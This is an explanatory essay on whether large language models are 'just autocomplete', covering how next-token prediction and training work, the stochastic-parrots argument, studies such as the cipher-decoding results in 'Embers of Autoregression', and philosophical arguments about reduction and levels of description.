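# Are large language models more than autocomplete? The reductionism debate and the evidence from concept combination

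## How language models predict text, and what "just autocomplete" claims

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and calculates how probable each possible next piece is. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants are built on such models. Because developers train these models on prediction, people often describe them as "just autocomplete", after the phone keyboard feature that suggests the next word. The description is partly true, but people use it to claim several different things, and telling them apart requires some understanding of how the prediction works.

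### From one token to a whole text

A language model predicts text in pieces called *tokens*, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In an example from *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a sentence breaks off after "process of knowledge" and a model continues it with six tokens: "acquisition", a comma, "justification", another comma, "and", and "understanding". A model can spell out any word, however rare, because its vocabulary also includes fragments as small as single letters.

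Given the text so far (the *context*), the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. *Next-token prediction* means only assigning a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far.

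To produce text, a program has to pick one token from the list of probabilities. The simplest rule is to always pick the most probable token, but this makes the prose generic and repetitive, and identical every time the context is the same. The usual practice is to sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" comes up about 44 times in a hundred. Whoever runs the model can also make the probabilities more or less uneven by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. In the textbook example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 gives the four words nearly equal chances. None of these choices changes the trained network.

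The program then adds the chosen token to the end of the context and runs the model again on the longer text. If the draw gave "all", the next input is "So long and thanks for all". The loop continues until the draw produces a special token that marks the end. From the second step onwards, the model's predictions depend partly on its own earlier output. This is one difference from a keyboard that suggests a word and waits for a person to accept it.

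A model can answer a question using the same loop. If the context is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by a cue that an answer comes next, then "Charles" should receive a high probability, and once "Charles" is in the context, "Darwin" should too. In a chat assistant, the software puts instructions before the user's message, and the model continues the combined text.

### What pretraining minimises

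Useful probabilities come from *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. The text supplies its own answers, so nobody has to label anything. At each position the model assigns its probabilities, the training program looks up which token in fact comes next, and it computes a penalty, the *loss*:

loss = −log (probability the model gave to the actual next token)

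The loss uses the natural logarithm. Suppose the context is "The capital of Texas is" and the next word is "Austin". A model that gave "Austin" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, while one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30, about ten times as much. The loss would be zero at a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The training program averages the loss over many positions and slightly adjusts the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, in the direction that lowers the average. It then repeats the process on more text. During pretraining, the context is always the real text, even where the model would have written something different.

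The loss measures how well a network predicts the text, not whether the text is true. If the training text continues "The capital of Texas is hot in August", the right answer is "hot", and the 0.8 on "Austin" raises the loss. Knowing facts lowers the loss only when it helps predict what people wrote. The loss also doesn't depend on how a network arrives at its probabilities. When the next word is "Austin", two networks that both gave it 0.8 get the same loss of 0.22, even if they computed that probability differently. Much of the argument over "just autocomplete" depends on this second point.

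### Tables of counts and neural networks

An *n-gram table* is a much older way to get next-word probabilities, and is probably what many people picture when they hear "autocomplete". It records how often each word followed the last few words in some collection of text, and needs no further theory of language. In the n-gram chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley, California. The word "want" occurs 927 times and "to" follows it 608 times, so the table gives "to" after "want" a probability of 608/927, or 0.66.

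Models predict better when they use longer contexts. The textbook reports tests on *Wall Street Journal* text of three models trained on 38 million words of the same newspaper. Converted into the loss defined above, the results are about 6.9 per word for a model that uses only the frequency of single words, 5.1 for one that uses the previous word, and 4.7 for one that uses the previous two. But the number of possible contexts grows very quickly with their length. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows about 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> different four-word sequences, nearly all of which never occur in his works. The Shakespeare table has only seven continuations for "It cannot be", and one sentence Jurafsky and Martin generated from it, "It cannot be but so", appears word for word in *King John*. More text only partly solves this, because people constantly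 write new sentences, and even the whole web is too small for reliable counts of long contexts.

The Texas example shows the limitation. A table that uses only the last two words, "Texas is", returns whatever tended to follow them, without taking into account that the sentence is about the capital. A table that uses the last four words, "capital of Texas is", may well return "Austin". But if the sentence is "The capital of Texas, as every schoolchild there learns, is", the last four words mention neither the capital nor the state.

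Early phone keyboards worked from such tables. According to *Security and Privacy Preserving Deep Learning* (2020), Google's keyboard looked up the preceding words in an n-gram model before the company changed its method, and *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019) describes keyboard models of at most 1.5 million entries. *Two Models are Better than One* (2022) examined a model extracted from a later version of Google's app and found a small neural network with a dictionary of 9,502 words. So "autocomplete" is an ambiguous comparison, since it may refer to a lookup in a table of counts or to a network whose workings are much harder to describe.

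Nearly all current large language models use a kind of neural network called a *transformer*. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the list at one position take in information from earlier positions, near or far. The context can run to tens of thousands of words. The same weights process every sentence, so training on one sentence can change the predictions for many others, whereas changing one row of a table leaves the other rows the same.

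### What happens after pretraining

A model that has only been through pretraining is a *base model*. It continues text, so it may continue a user's instructions instead of following them. Bowman (2023) points out in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that a base model given one exam question may well produce a second. Developers therefore add *post-training*. In instruction tuning, they train the model further on requests paired with good responses, using the same next-token loss as before. In preference training, people (usually) mark which of two responses is better, and an algorithm shifts the model towards producing the preferred kind. Developers also train models on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. These last two methods score whole responses instead of training the model to match the next token of an existing text.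 All three methods change the same weights that pretraining set.

### Five claims in one phrase

With this much in place, "it's just autocomplete" comes apart into five claims.

The *training claim* is that developers trained the model to predict the next token. This is true of pretraining and, in a slightly looser sense, of instruction tuning, but it is incomplete once developers also train the model on preferences and rewards. Bowman, who worked at New York University and at the AI company Anthropic, grants that pretraining "resembles the autocomplete task", and nobody in the dispute seriously denies this.

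The *output claim* is that the model produces text one token at a time from a probability distribution. This is true of the usual models, including the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Some language models, such as BERT, instead fill gaps using the words on both sides, but people mostly use those to sort text rather than write it. Mathematically, producing one token at a time restricts a model very little. The probability of a whole document equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. Any distribution over whole documents can therefore take this form, and *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) treats generating token by token as statistically equivalent to generating the document at once. If an ideal author's essays followed a certain distribution, a perfect next-token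 predictor for that author would write essays from the same distribution. The equivalence doesn't show whether any real network comes close to this.

The other three claims are the ones in dispute.

The *mechanism claim* is that the model works only from surface patterns of words, without representing what the words are about. This is true by construction for an n-gram table, because the 0.66 for "to" after "want" is a ratio of two counts. For a transformer, it is a hypothesis about what the weights do. The 0.8 on "Austin" might come only from how often the words "capital", "Texas" and "Austin" appear together. It might also come from an internal state that stands for Texas, which the network uses in the same way for questions about the state's governor or its neighbours. The loss would be the same in both cases, so the training claim does not establish the mechanism claim. The training claim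 does not refute it either, since surface patterns may be enough for a low loss on much text.

The *novelty claim* is that a model can only rearrange what its training text already contained. A new sentence is not enough to refute it, because even a table of n-gram counts can produce a phrase that its corpus lacks. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a corpus that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but not "ruby slippers"; standard corrections to the table reserve a little probability for such unseen pairs. The harder test is whether a model can combine familiar ideas so that the result has properties of its own, which is why the study of concept combination, as in "peeled apple", bears on the dispute.

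The *meaning claim* is that a model does not understand its words or mean anything by them. It can be true even if the mechanism claim is false. Someone may accept that a network has and uses an internal state for Texas, but still hold that the word "Texas" means nothing to the network. On this view, meaning requires *grounding*, which is a connection, through perception, action or use, between words and the things they are about. Experiments on the internal state alone will not persuade someone who holds this view.

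People who use the phrase as a dismissal generally start from the training and output claims, which are safe, and conclude one or more of the others. Most of the disagreement is about that inference. Bowman grants that the premise is "technically correct in some cases" but thinks it gives a misleading picture of what models come to represent. In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) discuss three common criticisms, the first being that these models can only predict next words. They reply that a simple training objective can leave a network with internal representations of grammar and of relations between concepts that it was not explicitly trained to form, and that this does not require the model to "really" understand anything. They thus reject the inference from the training claim to the mechanism claim but do not contest the meaning claim.

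*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists "just autocomplete" first and traces it to a confusion between the training objective and the deployed system. Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, cites GeneGPT, a language model with access to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This is a good reason to consider the whole product when describing what it can do. However, it is a weak reply to the claim about mechanism, because a critic can say that the databases held the answers and the predictor was still matching patterns. Lin himself says that the predictor did not change.

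Lin also describes current models as next-token predictors "at the mechanistic level". Under the definitions above, this description amounts to the output and training claims and leaves open how the network computes its probabilities. His scheme has no separate entry for the mechanism claim, and he assumes that models have rich internal representations. He deals with copying by distinguishing between kinds of memory, namely what the weights hold, what the current context holds, and what the product stores elsewhere. In response to the charge of memorisation, he says that most output recombines patterns from many sources, which a defender of the novelty claim could fully accept. He deals with understanding by distinguishing competence at tasks from agency, and credits models with a good deal of competence while denying them human-like understanding. He says his framework does not settle whether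 they genuinely understand.

He also distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from any particular sample drawn from it. This distinction has no counterpart among the five claims, but it is useful for the experiments. A foolish or brilliant answer is only one draw at one temperature, so a test that reports one answer per question provides less evidence about the model than it seems to.

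## The case that language models only predict words

People who hold that language models only predict words often call them "stochastic parrots", where *stochastic* means governed by chance. The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). Most of the paper concerns the energy that large models use and the biased, largely unexamined text that developers train them on, and the models it discusses, such as BERT and GPT-3, are older than ChatGPT. In a section on why fluent output misleads people, Bender and colleagues define a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on the probabilities with which these forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". A linguistic form is a word or sentence considered only as a string of marks or sounds.

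The main reason Bender and colleagues give is that a language pairs forms with meanings, but training text supplies only the forms, so a model trained on it has no access to the meanings. They also argue that people in conversation have intentions, share some background and keep track of what the other person thinks, while a model's output isn't based on any of this or on a model of the world. In their view, the text seems coherent because readers interpret language as though someone meant it. One of their examples is a long, fluent biography of the leader of the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company, which GPT-3 produced from a short prompt. They also point out that BERT had set records on tests of language understanding, but when other researchers altered test items to remove accidental cues, they found that systems of this kind had been relying on those cues.

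Bender has since added a blunter description, "synthetic text extruding machine". She explains in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* that "stochastic parrot" was one of several attempts to describe vividly what language models do when people use them to produce text. She denies ever having said that "AI is a stochastic parrot".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has also long complained about the lack of models of the world. Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, cites Marcus and Ernest Davis alongside Bender when he contrasts language models with human speakers, but his own argument is different.

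### What a question to a model asks

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues that someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking the model which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of the vast public body of English text, rather than who first walked on the Moon. The model's response, "Neil Armstrong", is a good answer to that question about words. The model performs the same operation when it completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", although to a reader the Moon answer is a fact about the real world, the Frodo answer is a fact about a novel, and the rhyme hardly states a fact at all.

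He argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He illustrates the difference with the nursery rhyme. We can perhaps say that a model knows that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that anyone knows *that twinkle twinkle little*.

On this view, post-training changes little, because the model still predicts words. Shanahan imagines a divisive politician called Boris Frump. A base model might continue "Boris Frump is a" with high praise or an insult, whereas a model trained on the preferences of politically neutral raters might continue with "well-known politician". The user is then asking which words, among those that users and raters would approve of, are most likely to come next.

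He also considers the reply that training may have produced internal mechanisms that deserve names such as "knowledge" or "belief". He answers that no such mechanism can be sensitive to truth, because the model cannot check its words against an external reality. An encyclopedia also contains knowledge, but nobody thinks it literally knows anything.

This argument is about when to use the words "know" and "believe", and it does not settle the mechanism claim. Shanahan rejects the crudest version of the novelty claim. He writes that a model that only cut and pasted fragments of its training text could not solve new reasoning problems, and he thinks it plausible that a large model acquires a fairly general ability to complete patterns. For example, given a prompt in which "brink, brank" leads to "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" leads to "spluffy", the most likely continuation of "crick, crack"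 is "cruck".

Some readers nevertheless took the paper as support for the view that a chatbot is just a next-token predictor. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that he does not hold this view and regrets some of his wording. He had written that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now say "cast as". He argues that the word "belief" fits a system poorly if it can only converse, since it cannot walk over to a pot and see whether it is full of water. The word becomes more apt as developers add images, tools and finally a robot's body. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) finds little reason to believe what models say about their own consciousness, but still calls current models "surely more than" stochastic parrots.

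### From predicting words to having only word patterns

Popular versions of the case go further than Shanahan does. In *The Atlantic* in June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper wrote that language models make "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another" rather than think, and that they "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything. Kelsey Piper quotes both passages in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) and objects that this describes a base model, not the assistants people use.

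Riley is more explicit about mechanism in his essay *In defense of stochastic parrots* (2026). In a story he calls "overly simplistic yet defensible", a model guesses at hidden words, such as the "seven" after "Four score and", and makes notes on its guesses in a "statistical word ledger". When a user types something, the model consults the ledger and guesses what should follow, even if nobody has written the prompt before, as with "What is a splurge minus a gibbons?" Riley finds "stochastic" a near-perfect word for this guessing, and he accepts "parrot" because there is no conscious creature inside the machine. He does not think the label makes models useless, since millions of people find them useful, and he wants them kept out of schools precisely because they are useful to students. Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, objected to his suggestion that they had meant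 the phrase as derogatory, and Riley reworded the passage. He acknowledges that developers have added other kinds of training since 2021, but replies that what goes in and what comes out is still language.

No single writer sets out the whole argument, and Shanahan would not accept all of it. Its strongest form runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token of a text (the training claim).
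2. In use, the model produces one token after another from a probability distribution (the output claim).
3. Text contains only linguistic forms, without the things that the forms are about.
4. So a model can learn from text only how forms combine.
5. So it works from surface patterns of words and does not represent what the words are about (the mechanism claim).
6. So it does not understand its words or mean anything by them (the meaning claim).

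The premise that text contains only forms is reasonable for a model trained on text alone. Bender and Koller defend it with their octopus thought experiment, which concerns understanding. The step to the claim about mechanism is doubtful, because how forms combine depends partly on how the world is. "Burundi" often follows "The country to the south of Rwanda is" because Burundi is south of Rwanda. As with Texas and Austin, a network could make the prediction from separate word patterns or from an internal layout, in this case of which countries border which, and it could learn either from text alone. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that training leads networks to learn word patterns rather than internal layouts.

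Riley assumes this premise when he describes the model as a ledger. A ledger is much like the n-gram table of the previous section, and it has no entry for his splurge and gibbons question, so something else has to produce a response from the parts of the question. Bender and colleagues support the premise by arguing that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This is a good reason to doubt that a model has intentions towards its readers or any picture of their minds, but a weaker reason to deny that it has a model of the world, since a text about rivers contains information about rivers no matter who it is written for. Shanahan does not need the further premise, because he bases his conclusion about belief directly on the lack of contact with the world, so experiments on a network's internal workings would not change his mind.

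### Traces of prediction in what models do

If a model works only from word patterns, its success should depend on how common those patterns are, even in tasks where frequency ought to make no difference. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this dependence in *Embers of Autoregression*. ("Autoregression" means predicting each token from the ones before it.) Most of their eleven tasks have a simple procedure that leads to exactly one right answer.

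One task was to decode shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" GPT-4 was given the shift, one worked example, and 100 sentences from a news site for each of the 25 possible shifts. It decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded only 2% with a shift of 2, and less than 3% with every remaining shift. The three shifts on which it succeeded are also the most common in a large sample of web text. Writers use a shift of 1 as the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and people in online forums use 13 (called rot-13) to hide spoilers. Anyone who understands how to undo shifts of 1 and 3 can also undo a shift of 2. GPT-4's results therefore look much more like familiarity with particular ciphers than an understanding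 of the method, and they are the best single piece of behavioural evidence for the word-prediction view.

The probability of the answer mattered as well. The researchers used rot-13 to encode ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and strings made by replacing some of the words and shuffling the order, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly, but only 13% of the altered strings. The researchers also changed single words in ordinary sentences. When the correct answer ended in "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl".

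McCoy and colleagues predicted this effect with Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Here the input is the coded message and the output is a candidate answer. The first factor on the right measures how well the candidate fits the code, and the second measures how probable the candidate is as text in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first factor favours the correct answer, "owl", over "own" by 20 to 1, while the second favours "own" by 1,000 to 1. Their product favours "own" by 50 to 1, so the model gets the answer wrong. If the model read the code perfectly, the first factor would be zero for "own", and it would be ruled out however common it is in ordinary English. A preference for likely text therefore causes errors where a model has learned the procedure imperfectly.

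GPT-4 showed similar gaps on other tasks:

| Task | Common or likely case | Rare or unlikely case |
|---|---|---|
| Putting reversed words back in order | likely sentence: 97% | shuffled words: 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | likely sentence: 83% | shuffled words: 28% |
| Forming a word from a list of words | from first letters: 76% | from second letters: 3% |
| Sorting words | alphabetical order: 80% | reverse order: 32% |
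| Calculating with a given number | × 9/5, then + 32: 33% | × 7/5, then + 31: 0% |
| Multiplying two three-digit numbers | written in digits: 46% | in words with alternating capitals: 17% |

The formula with 9/5 and 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it appears all over the web, while the one with 7/5 and 31 has no special use. Sorting numbers served as a check, because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on one and 80% on the other. Trouble with letters inside tokens does not explain the failures, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 one-token words.

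In the counting task, the model had to say how many letters or words were in a list of 1 to 100 items. Longer lists were harder, as expected, but accuracy followed the frequency of the correct number in web text more closely than its size. For GPT-4 counting words, the rank correlation with accuracy (where 1 would be a perfect match in ordering) was 0.84 for frequency and 0.70 for size. In one example, it was given 29 copies of a letter and answered 30, a far more common number.

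McCoy and colleagues used a fact about training to predict where models would do badly, and few defenders of "just autocomplete" have evidence this good. However, it supports the mechanism claim less firmly than it may seem to. In the "owl" calculation, the model has both a preference for likely English and some ability to read the code, and the errors alone do not show what that ability is. It might be an imperfect general procedure, but it might also be partly memory, since the researchers point out that a model has probably seen common words in rot-13 during training. They claim only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that the network carries out the Bayesian calculation or that models cannot do these tasks. When they asked the models to work step by step, decoding accuracy rose substantially, though shifts of 1, 3 and 13 remained the easiest.

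They also compare the effects to human back pain, which is partly due to a spine that evolved for life on four legs. The comparison is helpful, but back pain is only evidence of four-legged ancestors, and people still walk on two legs. Similarly, the effects are evidence that the models were trained to predict words, but they don't show that the models can do nothing else.

McCoy and colleagues partly accept the objection that people, too, do better with frequent material. People process probable sentences more easily and perform better on tasks they have practised. They often read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as meaning that the daughter received the candle, and McCoy and colleagues think that people decoding the cipher might well write "own" for "owl". But the researchers expect frequency to affect people much less than models in tasks like these, because a person can apply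 one procedure to any shift. They did not test people on the same items, so the size of the difference is a guess.

### A model trained to reason

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with the September 2024 preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained with rewards to work through problems in steps before answering. With this further training, the gap GPT-4 had shown between common and rare tasks on the original tests almost vanished. The model formed words from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, and it did about as well on rare ciphers as on common ones.

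Scores near 100% can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 sorted them into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse order. When the coded sentences were less likely, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. OpenAI hides the model's intermediate steps but reports how many tokens they take up, and o1 used far more tokens on second letters than on first letters, for almost the same accuracy.

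The probability of the answer still had a large effect. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. McCoy and colleagues think that o1 probably also had a lot of next-word training, and that this could affect its answers in two ways. The model may favour likely text as it writes out its steps, or it may prefer lines of reasoning that end in a plausible-looking answer. They say one possible remedy is to give such steps to a component that does not use probabilities, such as a program that runs Python code.

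The GPT-4 in these tests dates from June 2023, and both it and the o1 preview are now old models, so their percentages are a poor guide to the size of the gaps in 2026 systems. But together the two studies are evidence against treating such failures as fixed properties of anything that predicts tokens, because both models produce text one token at a time and still differ enormously on the rare tasks.

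### How often word counts give the same prediction

Comparing a network's predictions with counts from its training text tests the mechanism claim more directly. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Since he had the complete training text, he could count how often any sequence occurred in it.

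He then built a large family of rules. Each rule keeps some of the most recent tokens, drops others, and replaces others with a wildcard that matches any token. For the context "the tired dog", one rule counts what came after exactly these three words in the training text. Another counts what came after "the", any one word, and "dog", so it also includes what followed "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". There are 378 distinct rules that use up to seven tokens of context. For each context, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the network's and checked whether both had the same most probable next token. With his richest sets of rules, they matched in 79% of cases, and in 68% for a transformer trained on Wikipedia.

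These figures are high, given that each rule is only a ratio of two counts, like the 0.66 for "to" after "want". The match was usually close for contexts that are common in the training text. It was also close for rare contexts where networks trained on the same text in a different order made the same prediction. As training went on, the predictions shifted from simple rules to rules that use more of the context.

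Still, Nguyen calls his result a description rather than an explanation, because he chooses the rule after seeing what the network predicted. Replacing the network with a table would require knowing in advance which of the 378 rules to use for each new context. Nguyen doesn't explain how a network does the equivalent. Infini-gram, a method that Liu and colleagues published in 2024, avoids the choice by always using the longest stretch of the context that also occurs in the training text.

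An average over tokens also gives every token the same weight, and much of any text is easy to predict. Counts alone make "of" a good guess after "The capital", but in the earlier sentence about what every schoolchild in Texas learns, even the seven tokens before "Austin" refer to neither the state nor a capital. A table could therefore agree with a network on four out of five tokens and still fail on most of the tokens that depend on an earlier fact or a step of reasoning. To support the mechanism claim, a table would have to match the network on those tokens, in large models as well as in a small one trained on children's stories.

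## The case that "just" confuses levels of description

Many people who object to "it's just autocomplete" accept what it says about how models are trained and what they output. They object to the word "just" because it implies that nothing else about the model needs explaining. Neither claim describes what the network does between reading a question and choosing a token.

### Reduction and elimination

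In philosophy, to *reduce* a thing is to explain it by something more basic, such as its parts or its origin. Physicists reduce heat to the energy of moving molecules, but they still believe that heat exists. To *eliminate* a thing is to deny that it exists. Chemists once held that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and they stopped believing in it when the oxygen theory replaced that account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Reduction*, most reductive views treat the reduced thing as real, as physicists do with heat.

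"The model answers questions by predicting one token after another" is a reduction, because it accepts that the model answers questions and describes how. "The model doesn't answer questions, it just predicts tokens" is an elimination, and it doesn't follow from the reduction, in the same way that the physics of molecules doesn't imply that nothing is hot. The step from one to the other is easy to miss because people also express reductions in deflating terms, such as when they say that heat is "nothing over and above" molecular motion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "greedy reductionism" for a related mistake, explaining a complex thing directly from its foundations while skipping the levels in between.

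As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* recounts, the philosopher W. V. Quine asked whether someone who explains pain as a state of the body has repudiated pain or given a theory of it, and he decided that this distinction between elimination and reduction was "unreal". If he is right, calling an answer "just" a series of token predictions would not diminish the answer, any more than calling pain "just" a state of the body would diminish pain.

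Shanahan avoids the problem because he does not mean the "just" and "really" in his own paper as metaphysical claims. He dislikes philosophical claims of the form "X is Y" in which "is" is meant metaphysically.

### The process that shaped a system

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies the distinction between levels to training in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He responds to readers who accept that developers add post-training but still see it as extra layers on a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction.

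Alexander begins with evolution, which shaped human beings for survival and reproduction. Someone working on a maths problem still thinks about maths, not about how the answer might lead to children. A monk can take a vow of celibacy with a brain that evolved because it helped his ancestors reproduce. So a system can be shaped for an aim that doesn't appear in the steps it carries out. In the same way, Alexander argues, training a model to predict the next token does not mean that it works out three plus three by noting that "ree", a fragment of "three", often occurs near "ix", a fragment of "six".

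He then makes the comparison more exact. Evolution chose the human learning process in roughly the way that AI companies chose next-token prediction, so next-token prediction itself corresponds to how people learn during their lives. Here he relies on *predictive coding*, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report next, compares the prediction with what arrives, and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. A brain that has to predict what a tiger will look, sound and feel like does best if it learns facts about tigers, such as that they pounce. His comparison has four levels:

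| Level | Human being | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | evolution, favouring survival and reproduction | AI companies, aiming at profit |
| Learning process | predicting the next sensation | predicting the next token |
| What learning produces | knowledge of tigers, methods of arithmetic | probably a model of the world and ordinary-looking reasoning |
| Underlying machinery | neurons and synapses | weights and numerical activity |

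Alexander concludes that people and models are both predictors at some levels of description and both more than predictors at others.

The comparison with evolution shows that the mechanism claim doesn't follow from the training claim, because a process with one aim can produce something that does much else. It doesn't show that a language model thinks. Evolution also produced organisms that do no maths, such as ferns, and training for prediction has equally varied results. Among models that look only at the previous word, the one with the lowest average loss on the restaurant sentences gives "to" its observed frequency of 0.66 after "want". An n-gram model is therefore also a solution to the problem of predicting words, so the "probably" in the third row of the table needs other evidence. Alexander cites an Anthropic study of how the model Claude predicts line breaks.

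The training objective can also affect how the finished system behaves. McCoy and colleagues predicted from the training objective that GPT-4 would decode ciphers into likely sentences, and it did. People similarly inherited a taste for sugar, which helped when food was scarce. This is compatible with Alexander's position, since he expects the strengths and weaknesses of people and models to depend on what each learned to predict. But it does mean that the training objective explains part of what a model does.

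Predictive coding mainly supports the stronger conclusion that people and models are predictors in much the same sense. Alexander says neuroscientists increasingly treat it as a key organising principle of the brain, but the theory remains contested, and he calls its resemblance to next-token prediction close but not exact. One difference is that a person's actions affect what they sense, whereas a model's predictions don't change the text it sees in pretraining. If the theory turned out to be wrong, the stronger conclusion would need other support, but the argument from evolution would be unaffected.

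A thought experiment from 2023 replaces the language model with chimpanzees but keeps the task of predicting words. In it, 100,000 chimpanzees live in sensory deprivation chambers and never meet. As adults, they receive unfinished texts that people wrote on the internet between 1991 and 2023, and they have to choose the next word from a complete list. The 1% who do best become the parents of the next generation through artificial wombs. The breeding continues for a trillion years, far longer than the roughly 4 to 13 million years since humans and chimpanzees separated.

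At first the animals would do hardly better than chance. Then mutations that made them choose "the" and "a" often would spread, followed by mutations that led them to complete "from time to" with "time" and "the Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Eventually some might work out from "Jeff Bezos is Amazon's CEO" how to complete "Amazon's CEO is". It would then be hard to tell their habits apart from knowledge and inference, which the breeding would have favoured because they improved predictions, just as choosing "the" did. On this view, a language model is better described as a product of next-token prediction than as a next-token predictor, because training keeps whatever improves predictions on the training text, and that need not be "about" prediction.

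The story shows how a narrow aim can reward broad abilities, but it is weaker as a forecast of what a network will learn. Some of its plausibility comes from the chimpanzee, which starts with a brain that can already learn and remember, while a network starts with random weights. The story also assumes that mutations could build something like knowledge of Paris into a brain, which is probably not how chimpanzee brains work. And it leaves open whether a creature bred entirely on text could use its abilities outside the chamber, where the problems would differ from those its ancestors were selected for solving.

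### Where the reduction should stop

If it is correct to strip a model down to token prediction, one can ask why anyone should stop there. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, press this question against people who hold the "just" view:

1. At a lower level, a language model only does arithmetic on arrays of numbers, so one could call it just a number cruncher and deny that it does anything with words.
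2. Nobody wants to say this, because training adjusted the numbers in order to predict tokens.
3. So what developers optimise a system to do helps to determine what the system is.
4. In post-training, developers optimise models to answer questions, give advice and so on.
5. So by the same standard, these models are more than next-token predictors.

Grzankowski and colleagues support the third step with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer sold it as one, adding colours and moulds to improve it for play. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues find little evidence that the company has changed the basic product to make it lubricate better, so they still count it as a water displacer. Redeveloping a product for a new use,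 rather than merely using it differently, changes what it is, and they regard post-training as redevelopment.

The argument works against critics who rely only on the training claim, because they define a model by its training history, and that history doesn't end with pretraining. However, the argument concerns what a system is for, and a system can acquire a new purpose without working differently. If engineers adjusted a table of word counts until it gave useful answers to customers, it would be a question answerer by this standard, but it would still be a table of counts. A critic may also have a better reason than training history to describe a model at the level of token prediction. Thinking of the model as a next-token predictor led McCoy and colleagues to expect a specific mistake, "own" in place of "owl", which they would have had no reason to expect from a "number cruncher".

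Kelsey Piper makes a similar case in The Argument with a demonstration. She typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an early and weak model, and it continued her words with an invented passage about a president who resigned under fire. An instruction-tuned assistant would try to answer the question. She adds that an assistant will produce very surprising text on request, and concludes that it can use prediction to produce either likely or unlikely text. A reader commented that fine-tuning merely shifts the distribution of predictions. The reader is right about the output claim, and a predictor should also produce surprising text if the request makes such text the likely response. But a shift in the distribution can come from any kind of change in the network, so the comment doesn't establish the mechanism claim either.

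Grzankowski and colleagues also consider what token prediction can explain. Suppose one model can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not about how to whisk an egg, while another is good at baking questions and can't answer any about baseball. Both models predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain the difference between them.

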